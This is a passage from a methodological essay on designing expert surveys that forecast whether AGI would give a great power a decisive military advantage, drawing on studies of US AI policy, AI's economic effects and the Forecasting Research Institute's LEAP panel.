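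The median probability for each of the five explanations was between 10 and 12.5 percent, but every explanation had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

These questions are about how likely war is to be the cause of an AI catastrophe, so the answers don't show how likely an AI-driven war is to end in one. Suppose two respondents give the same answers to the survey, putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and attributing a tenth of that, or 0.5 percent, to war. If one of them thinks a major AI-driven war has a 20 percent chance of happening, the implied chance that such a war ends in catastrophe is 0.005 / 0.2 = 2.5 percent. If the other thinks the war has only a 2 percent chance of happening, the implied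 chance is 0.005 / 0.02 = 25 percent.

The premise was also ambiguous. It covered any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without AGI, if AGI would have prevented it. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases but agreed that the instructions should have said so, and one respondent remembered being unsure. The survey's war option required AI to have contributed, so careful respondents presumably put such a war under "other".

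*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, has the most careful design. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online workshop. The experts' past employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA and an Energy Department laboratory. Participants assumed that the first AI system to speed up leading teams' research on algorithms tenfold would be developed in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it.

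They then supposed that a government-led project had done so, and estimated the chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would have primary control. The average was 46 percent, with 53 percent among the policy experts and 40 percent among the forecasters. With five people in one group and six in the other, that difference could easily be chance. Multiplying the averages gives a rough figure for both events:

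0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16

So the 46 percent corresponds to only about a 16 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the first such system if it is American and arrives by 2035.

Participants' reasons drew on knowledge that most AI researchers don't have. Some argued that the Defense Department has a large budget and more bipartisan support for spending it. One countered that the Energy Department has more high-performance computing, and another that military involvement might shut out the foreign researchers leading labs depend on.

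Control here means deciding when to start and stop development and how to deploy the resulting system. An intelligence agency could have that control even if no brigade or submarine used the system. One participant came close to raising the problem of integration, predicting that the first system would probably not be military and that the Defense Department would more likely control a later version adapted to its needs.

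### Briefings, "don't know" and discussion

The simplest remedy is to give respondents the background they lack, for example in a two-page briefing that explains how a military buys and tests software and describes one quick case and one slow one.

The choice of cases strongly affects respondents' estimates. Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed participants data on 35 past US innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the historical AI developments. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates of the likelihood of a government-led project because of the data. A briefing on integration featuring only GenAI.mil would probably raise estimates of fielding, while one featuring only submarines would probably lower them. Organizers should therefore include several kinds of cases and record estimates before and after respondents read them.

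Briefings also don't guarantee that people understand the question. The workshop's participants had read a handout of definitions, and the organizers clarified uncertainties before anyone gave a forecast. Several participants still missed that the question about military control assumed a government-led project. This made their early answers invalid, and nobody would have noticed in an ordinary online survey.

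A "don't know" option lets an AI researcher skip the part about procurement without leaving the survey. It works best if it is reserved for people who don't know enough about how armed forces adopt technology, because those questions should then go to somebody else. Respondents who know the subject but think it could go either way should give a probability. Without a "don't know" option, people who lack the knowledge tend to give a number anyway, as the researchers with a median confidence of 2 out of 6 did. Those running the survey should report how many people chose the option for each question.

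In a moderated discussion, an acquisition official can tell an AI researcher what a security accreditation involves, and the researcher can explain that AGI might write most of the paperwork. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used the IDEA protocol, in which people make private estimates, see and discuss one another's estimates and reasons, then estimate again in private. Unlike some older methods, the protocol doesn't push the group toward a consensus.

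The discussion didn't change many minds. For the main question, participants' first estimates predicted their last with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean that a straight-line formula could give the last estimates exactly from the first. R² would still be 1 if everyone had moved up by ten points, but the average change was also fairly small. Discussion may do more for questions about integration, where one side often lacks plain facts, than for a question on which everyone has the same facts and weighs them differently. Nobody seems to have measured this for AGI. The clearest benefit in the workshop was that several people discovered they had been answering a different question.

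### Dividing the question

Instead of teaching every respondent everything, researchers can divide the question so that each group answers the part it knows. Murray and colleagues cite a formula of this kind for the misuse of AI, which multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if they do. A military version could look like this:

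| Part | Who answers | What they need from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can the system do, and how many copies can run at once? | AI researchers | A list of tasks that matter in war |
| Would a great power field it by the end of 2040? | People who have bought, tested or introduced military systems | Which integration tasks the system could do itself |
| If a great power fielded it by then, would that power gain a decisive advantage? | Operational planners and specialists on rival armed forces | How reliable the system is and how fast it improves |

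The second and third parts assume that the fielding in the first part has happened. If a respondent gives a probability of 0.3 for fielding and 0.5 for a decisive advantage after fielding, the researcher can multiply them to get 0.15, the probability that both happen, without relying on the respondent to remember both steps.

Questions about experience are a better way than job titles to route each part to the right people. A colonel may have spent a career flying and never bought software, while an engineer at an AI company may have spent five years installing it on classified networks. One such question is "Have you worked on a project that put new software into use in an armed force?" Anderson-Samways and Delaney scored 82 candidates on their knowledge of government, knowledge of AI and forecasting record, then invited 26, aiming for a good mix across the group because few individuals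 were strong in all three. Murray and colleagues also found a shortage of people who know both AI and a particular field of risk, and are trying out language models as substitute estimators.

The multiplication assumes that AGI can't give a decisive advantage unless the armed forces field it, which may be false. An intelligence agency could use it for one devastating cyberattack, or a company's AGI could discover something that ordinary weapons factories then exploit. If the chance of a decisive advantage without fielding is 0.1, the calculation becomes:

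P(M | A) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22

Leaving out the other routes would understate the answer by almost a third, so the survey has to ask about them.

Splitting fielding into too many steps causes another problem. Suppose a researcher asks about six steps, such as funding, contracting, testing, data, training and doctrine, and a respondent gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed. The product is about 26 percent. If the respondent thinks each step is 95 percent likely but avoids such high numbers, the product should have been about 74 percent. Slightly low estimates at each step can therefore make failure look likely overall. The researcher should show the respondent the product and ask whether it looks right.

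The steps also depend on each other. An armed force that fields AGI within five years is probably well organized, frightened, or already at war, and any of these could change what it achieves afterward. The third question therefore has to include the deadline, as in "if a great power fielded it by the end of 2040". Bayesian networks can model such dependencies explicitly, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers for these networks from subject experts.

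### When the groups imagine different systems

Splitting the question into parts fails badly if the people answering them have different systems in mind. Pruet and colleagues found that AI's future is uncertain enough to allow incompatible pictures of the security landscape, and using the word AGI does little to specify which picture is meant.

Suppose the defense officials imagine an assistant that drafts plans and orders for officers to approve. They think it is 80 percent likely to be fielded, because the armed forces already use something similar, but only 5 percent likely to produce a decisive advantage if it is fielded. The AI researchers imagine a system that runs whole campaigns by itself, and they think it would be 50 percent likely to produce a decisive advantage if fielded. If asked about fielding, they would agree with the officials that generals are unlikely to hand over a campaign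 by 2040, and would put the chance at 10 percent.

| System | Chance of fielding | Chance of decisive advantage if fielded | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Campaign system | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Officials' fielding figure with researchers' effect figure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

If the survey combines the officials' fielding estimate with the researchers' effect estimate, it reports a 40 percent chance of a decisive advantage, which is far from what anyone in either group believes. That figure would apply to a system as easy to adopt as the assistant and as powerful as the campaign system, and neither group had such a system in mind.

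The same thing happens if the groups agree on the system but not on what counts as fielding it. An official may estimate a 95 percent chance that AGI will be fielded, meaning only that soldiers can open it in a browser. An AI researcher may then estimate a 50 percent chance that fielding it gives a decisive advantage, while picturing trained units that have reorganized around it.

To prevent this, the AI researchers should write a one-page description of the system before anyone makes an estimate. The defense experts should then question them until both groups can say which military tasks the system could do unaided. The page should also state what counts as fielding, for example that combat units have trained with the system and have authority to use it in war. Each group then answers its own part of the question about the system described. As a check, a few people from each group should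 answer both parts and describe what they pictured. If an official's effect estimate is 5 percent and a researcher's is 50, the moderator can ask whether they are still thinking of different systems or disagree about the same one.

If the groups can't choose one system because either might arrive, the survey needs a complete set of answers for each. If the two systems are equally likely, the figures in the table give 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent, about a ninth of the 40 percent that comes from mixing answers about the two systems.

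## Measuring timeline beliefs apart from conditional judgments

Even when defense experts and AI researchers picture the same system, a survey has to separate their timeline beliefs from their conditional judgments. A researcher can do this by asking each person how likely each level of AI progress is, what outcome they expect at each level, and what outcome they expect overall, and checking that the answers are consistent. The best example of this design is about the US economy rather than war.

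### The economic effects study

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours, between October 2025 and February 2026. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, about half from AI companies and half from US think tanks and similar organizations. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the American public also took part.

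Respondents considered three scenarios for the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate progress: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher as fast as most people.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can do the full range of demanding factory work.

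The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a professional, whether or not anyone uses it. A forecast conditional on the rapid scenario therefore depends partly on how much adoption the respondent expects, just as P(M | A) depends partly on whether the respondent expects armed forces to field AGI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows median answers for each group. Growth is annual US GDP growth from 2045 to 2049, and participation is the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050.

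| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not, but their overall growth forecasts stayed close to the recent rate of 2.4 percent. They most often explained this by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity and personal computers, for example, took decades to raise productivity. Even under rapid progress, they expected growth of 3.5 percent, which Karger and colleagues note is about how fast the United States grew from 1992 to 2001.

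The economists' figures for growth from 2025 to 2029 fit together well. Their median forecasts were 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.47 percent

Their median overall forecast was 2.5 percent. Individuals can still contradict themselves when the group's figures agree, so each person's answers need checking too.

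### Checking that answers cohere

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on each person's answers. Some flagged likely typing errors, such as a growth forecast above 30 percent, and others flagged contradictions, such as shares of the workforce that added up to more than 100 percent. The team emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers were flagged and invited them to correct any mistakes.

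Karger and colleagues excluded answers on the basis of only one check. If someone's overall forecast for an outcome lay outside the range of their three scenario forecasts and they didn't revise it, the researchers dropped that person's answers on that outcome. A person who expects growth of between 2 and 4 percent in every scenario can't expect 5 percent overall.

Following up with economists about their mistakes hardly changed the results. For example, their median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 under rapid progress fell from 3.5 to 3.3 percent. But the main growth results include 64 of the 69 economists and only 261 of the 401 members of the public, who received no follow-up emails. The emails probably explain only part of this difference, because economists are also more used to such questions.

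A military survey would need stricter checks. The planner from the earlier example gives 0.5 for a decisive advantage with AGI, 0.05 without it, 0.41 overall and 0.1 for the chance of AGI. The overall forecast lies between the two conditional ones, so it passes the check that led to exclusion. Another check compared the overall forecast with the one implied by the other answers, which is 0.095 for this planner, but it flagged only differences of more than five times the overall forecast. The planner's difference would have to exceed 2.05, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

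Such a wide tolerance is reasonable for catching typing errors in growth forecasts, especially since the weighted average is only approximate for medians. It is exact for probabilities, so a researcher could ask respondents about any difference larger than about five percentage points. The easiest way is to show them the total their answers imply and ask which answer they want to change.

Karger and colleagues also flagged people who expected AI progress to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85 percent of the other respondents. They told participants that unusual answers were allowed, but an email about such an answer might still persuade a dissenter to conform. Organizers of a military survey should probably follow up only on contradictions and likely typing errors.

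### What the economists disagree about

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI and economic growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the forecasts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. For growth, they proceeded as follows:

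1. They fitted one bell curve to each economist's overall forecast and another to the same economist's forecast under rapid progress, using the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.
2. From these curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they calculated the mean and variance of growth if progress is not rapid. This combined the slow and moderate scenarios. They left out economists whose answers implied a negative variance, which is impossible.
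3. They pooled the forecasts. This is like picking an economist at random, picking a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and then drawing an outcome from that economist's curve for the scenario.
4. They divided the variance of the pooled outcomes into four parts.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
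| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own answers. Disagreement between economists accounts for only 16.4 percent of the variance (16.1 plus 0.3), and 98 percent of that disagreement is about what happens within a scenario. The other outcomes show the same pattern. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, not about how soon it will arrive.

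Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely didn't expect it to have much larger effects. Under rapid progress, their median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was 3.3 percent, compared with 3.5 percent among the other economists. For 2045 to 2049, their median was higher, at 4.0 percent compared with 3.3 percent, but the two groups' answers overlapped heavily.

In February 2026, researchers gave a shorter version of the survey to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys every month. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main study, but expected growth of 3.0 percent in that scenario, close to the main study's 3.3 percent. The two samples contained different economists, so the results don't prove that anyone changed their mind. But they show an advantage of asking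 the questions separately, since researchers may be able to update the scenario probabilities without asking for every conditional judgment again.

The calculation may overstate disagreement about effects. If two economists pictured different robots in the rapid scenario and therefore gave different growth forecasts, the calculation would count the difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because most respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

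Combining the slow and moderate scenarios causes a similar problem. An economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress disagree about the pace of AI, but the calculation counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. The error is probably small. The two scenarios' growth forecasts differ by about 0.6 points, so if economists' relative weights on them typically vary by about 30 percentage points, the error is roughly 1 percent of the total variance. That is more than the 0.3 percent from disagreement about the scenarios' likelihood, but far less than 16.1 percent.

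### Why military forecasts may be different

Disagreement about pace has little effect on growth forecasts partly because economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. In this method, the variance due to disagreement about pace is:

variance of the economists' probabilities of rapid progress × (mean outcome with rapid progress − mean outcome without it)²

The two mean growth rates for 2025 to 2029, back-calculated from the published figures, differ by only about one percentage point. Growth could easily vary by more than that for other reasons. Even if 14 percent of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it wouldn't happen, disagreement about pace would have accounted for only about 5 percent of the variance.

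The same method can give the opposite result. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance, and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2.0 percent if it doesn't. The second gives it a 10 percent chance, and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. In this example, disagreement about pace accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3 percent.

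A decisive military advantage may be more like this second case, because many people who consider it possible think it would require AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts' probabilities of AGI average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their values for P(M | A) average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to their probabilities of AGI, while everyone gives 0.1 for P(M | not A). Then:

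Disagreement about AGI's arrival: 0.3² × (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.0225

Disagreement about AGI's effects: 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02

The two kinds of disagreement matter almost equally in this example. The experts disagree much more about AGI than the economists did about rapid progress, which seems plausible for a group that includes both AI researchers and skeptical planners.

But military experts might also disagree more about effects than economists do. Economists have long records of growth to start from. Karger and colleagues displayed these records prominently in their survey and say this may have anchored the answers. No such record exists for decisive advantages gained from AGI. Confusion about the premise, such as whether AGI comes with capable robots, would also count as disagreement about effects. Researchers running a military survey therefore need to do their own calculation instead of assuming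 that the economists' result applies.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

FRI has used part of this design for questions closer to war. In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a global catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert gave these probabilities of such a catastrophe related to AI:

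| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The risk by 2050 or 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress, a much larger difference than for economic growth. Experts who agree about the risk in each scenario could therefore have very different overall forecasts if they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. FRI says the comparison only partly identifies how much risk rapid progress would add.

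FRI's summary doesn't give an estimate for moderate progress, which LEAP's experts consider the most likely scenario. Suppose an expert assigns probabilities of 25, 55 and 20 percent to slow, moderate and rapid progress, and agrees with the median risk estimates for 2100 of 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress. If moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, the overall risk is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percent. If it is as dangerous as rapid progress, the overall risk is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8 percent. Researchers who want an overall forecast therefore need to ask about moderate progress too.

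The panel also put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent by 2100 under rapid progress. The median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30 percent under slow progress. Some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. One expert might count a nuclear war over AGI as an AI catastrophe because AGI was the reason for the war, while another might not because nuclear weapons killed the victims. A military survey should specify in advance whether such cases count as AI catastrophes.

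Another question in the wave will be much easier to score. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Researchers can check one of these forecasts within a few years if one of the two scenarios happens. A defense survey could include similar questions, such as how many brigades will have trained with AI planners by 2031, as an early test of respondents' judgment about military integration.

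LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so researchers could link each member's answers in the security and geopolitics wave to the probabilities that member gave for the AI scenarios. This would be more informative than comparing two surveys of different people.

### Probabilities or predicted votes

To separate experts' beliefs about timelines from their beliefs about effects, a survey needs the probability they assign to each scenario. LEAP originally asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Their answers averaged 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress, and FRI first reported these figures as the scenarios' probabilities.

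In the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who predicts that 30 percent of panelists will choose slow progress should answer 30 whether they are 51 percent or 99 percent sure of that prediction.

For example, suppose two experts both answer 23 percent for rapid progress. The first is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of panelists to call it rapid anyway. The second thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. (The second expert has given the average of the possible vote shares.) The first expert's probability of rapid progress is zero, and the second's is 23 percent. If a decisive military advantage has a 60 percent chance with rapid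 progress and a 10 percent chance without it, their overall forecasts should be:

First expert: 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

Second expert: 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.215

A researcher who treated both answers as probabilities would give both experts a forecast of 0.215.

Election researchers face the same problem. Barnfield (2025) explains that calculating probabilities from vote shares with any precision requires knowing the variance of the vote-share estimates. Suppose an expert expects 30 percent of panelists to choose rapid progress, which needs 40 percent to come first. The chance that it comes first is about 2 percent if the expert's uncertainty about the share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and about 31 percent if the standard deviation is 20 points.

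Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied to Bouchard that the question makes it possible to reward accurate forecasts, because the panel's votes will eventually provide an answer. Murphy also defended presenting the results as probabilities, but that defense doesn't solve the problem of the two experts, which Bouchard seems to be right about. In December 2025, FRI changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, now has the corrected wording too.

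Karger and colleagues asked a better question, about the probability that each scenario would be the one an expert panel chose most often. But their instructions also told respondents that LEAP's experts had, on average, predicted vote shares of 30 percent for slow progress, 48 percent for moderate progress and 22 percent for rapid progress. These numbers could have anchored their answers. The economists' average probability for moderate progress was 47 percent, close to the 48 percent they had seen. But their averages for the other two scenarios differed from the vote shares by about 8 or 9 points, so they can't simply have copied the numbers.

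Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, and that respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option. Murphy answered that they could choose slow progress as the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. By late 2026, AI often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the software part of the scenario no longer looks too ambitious as a minimum. Still, a defense survey should include a scenario in which AI hardly improves from the day of the survey, and researchers would have to update it each time they repeat the survey.

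### Dividing the gap between two groups

Once a survey has real probabilities, a researcher can calculate how much of the gap between two groups comes from timelines. Here is an invented example, in which A is AGI by the end of 2035 and M is a decisive advantage by the end of 2040:

| | AI researchers | Defense planners | Average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
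| P(M given A) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| P(M given not A) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| P(M) | 0.50 | 0.10 | | 0.40 |

The gap in P(M) is the sum of three parts:

Timelines: difference in P(A) × [average P(M | A) − average P(M | not A)]

Effects with AGI: average P(A) × difference in P(M | A)

Effects without AGI: average P(not A) × difference in P(M | not A)

In this example, the parts are:

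Timelines: 0.6 × (0.45 − 0.075) = 0.225

Effects with AGI: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Effects without AGI: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

Beliefs about timelines account for 56 percent of the gap, beliefs about what AGI would do account for 38 percent, and beliefs about a world without AGI account for 6 percent.

The formula uses averages because the importance of timelines depends on what people think AGI would do. If the planners adopted only the researchers' timeline, their forecast would rise by 0.15, from 0.10 to 0.25. If they had already adopted the researchers' views on effects, their forecast would start at 0.20, and adopting the timeline would raise it by 0.30, to 0.50. The formula's 0.225 is the average of the two increases, and a careful report would give all three numbers. An official who plans to brief the planners on AI progress should look at the 0.15, because a briefing that affected only their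 timelines could change their forecast by that much.

The formula is exact for two individuals or for groups whose members all give the same answers. In real groups, the average P(M) also depends on whether the people who think AGI is likely are the ones who expect it to matter most. To account for this, the researcher adds each group's covariance between P(A) and P(M | A) − P(M | not A). For the intelligence analyst and the retired admiral in the first section, the covariance is −0.025, so their average answers imply a P(M) of 0.325 even though both gave 0.30.

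Group averages can also hide larger disagreements. Karger and colleagues found less disagreement between their groups than within them. *Introducing LEAP* similarly reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. LEAP's policy experts include people from organizations such as RAND, but the panel has no separate group for military planners, so defense experts could still differ.

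### Finding events that would change a forecast

Researchers can know that two groups disagree about timelines without knowing what evidence would settle the matter. FRI's conditional trees are designed to find that evidence. Experts suggest earlier events that could bear on the final outcome, and researchers look for the ones that would change the forecast most. In the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, Murphy described this search for the underlying causes of disagreement as closely connected to asking for numbers.

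One simple way to compare events is to calculate the average change each would cause. For an event E:

Expected change = P(E) × |P(M | E) − P(M)| + P(not E) × |P(M | not E) − P(M)|

Suppose a planner's P(M) is 0.10. The table compares three events that could happen by the end of 2028, with invented probabilities.

| Event | P(E) | P(M given E) | P(M given not E) | Expected change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
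| Brigades with AI planners win four out of five exercises against equally equipped brigades | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| A navy tracks every submarine in an exercise for a month | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| A great power publishes a new military AI strategy | 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.002 |

The submarine exercise would change the planner's mind a lot, but it is so unlikely that waiting for it would teach the planner little on average. The strategy document will probably appear but would hardly change the planner's mind. The brigade exercises are the most useful to watch. To extend the tree, the researcher asks the planner to suppose that the AI-assisted brigades have won, then looks for the later event that would most change the new forecast of 0.30.

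Trees can also show how much of a disagreement a single event could resolve. Take the AI researchers and defense planners from the previous example. Suppose the researchers give a 70 percent chance, and the planners 20 percent, that AI will complete a year-long scientific project without help by the end of 2029. If it does, the researchers would raise their probability of AGI by 2035 from 0.8 to 0.9, and the planners would raise theirs from 0.2 to 0.7. If it doesn't, consistency requires them to lower their probabilities to about 0.57 and 0.075. With their views on effects unchanged, their forecasts of a decisive advantage would be:

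| | AI researchers | Defense planners | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| If AI completes the project | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| If it doesn't | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The gap narrows by only about a fifth whatever happens, so the researcher would also have to look for an event that bears on AGI's military effects, such as the brigade exercises.

These events are only signs, so staging easier exercises to let the AI-assisted brigades win would not make a decisive advantage more likely.

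### Comparing separate answers

Many surveys ask separate questions about when AGI will arrive and about war. A researcher can then cross-tabulate the answers by comparing what people who expect AGI say about war with what everyone else says. The survey behind the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) asked the same people about both, so it might allow this comparison if researchers can get the individual answers.

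Such a comparison costs nothing extra, and respondents who dislike conditional questions can't reject a premise that nobody has given them. But people who expect AGI may differ from the others in ways that also affect their views on war. About 259 of the survey's 447 respondents expected AGI by 2036. Suppose that 240 of the 447 expect upheaval in general. Of these, 192 expect AGI, and half of them foresee a great-power war whether or not they expect AGI. Of the 207 who expect more stability, 67 expect AGI, and a quarter foresee a war, again whether or not they expect AGI. Then:

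War among people who expect AGI: (0.5 × 192 + 0.25 × 67) / 259 = 44 percent

War among everyone else: (0.5 × 48 + 0.25 × 140) / 188 = 31 percent

The 13-point difference arises only because people who expect upheaval are more likely to expect both AGI and war. Within each type of respondent, expecting AGI has no connection with expecting war, so the difference doesn't show that these experts think AGI would make war more likely. A researcher can compare people with similar views on other kinds of upheaval, but they may still differ in ways the survey didn't measure. The respondents came from the Atlantic Council's own network, so the result might not apply to other security experts.

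Even without such differences, a cross-tabulation would have a problem, because people's answers about war are overall forecasts, not conditional judgments. Suppose everyone gives P(M | A) = 0.6 and P(M | not A) = 0.1. If people who expect AGI give it a 75 percent chance on average and everyone else gives it 25 percent, their average forecasts of M will be 0.475 and 0.225. The difference between the two groups is 0.25, half of the 0.5 by which they all think AGI would raise the probability of M.

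If the survey recorded probabilities of AGI instead of a yes or no, a researcher could plot them against the forecasts of M, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a probability of 1. In this example, the line would correctly reach 0.6. But this works only if people's conditional judgments don't vary with their timelines. The analyst thinks AGI would make a decisive advantage five times as likely, and the admiral thinks nine times. Because they have different timelines but the same overall forecast, the line through their answers is flat, which wrongly suggests that neither of them thinks AGI matters. The researcher could have learned their conditional judgments by asking each of them two more questions.
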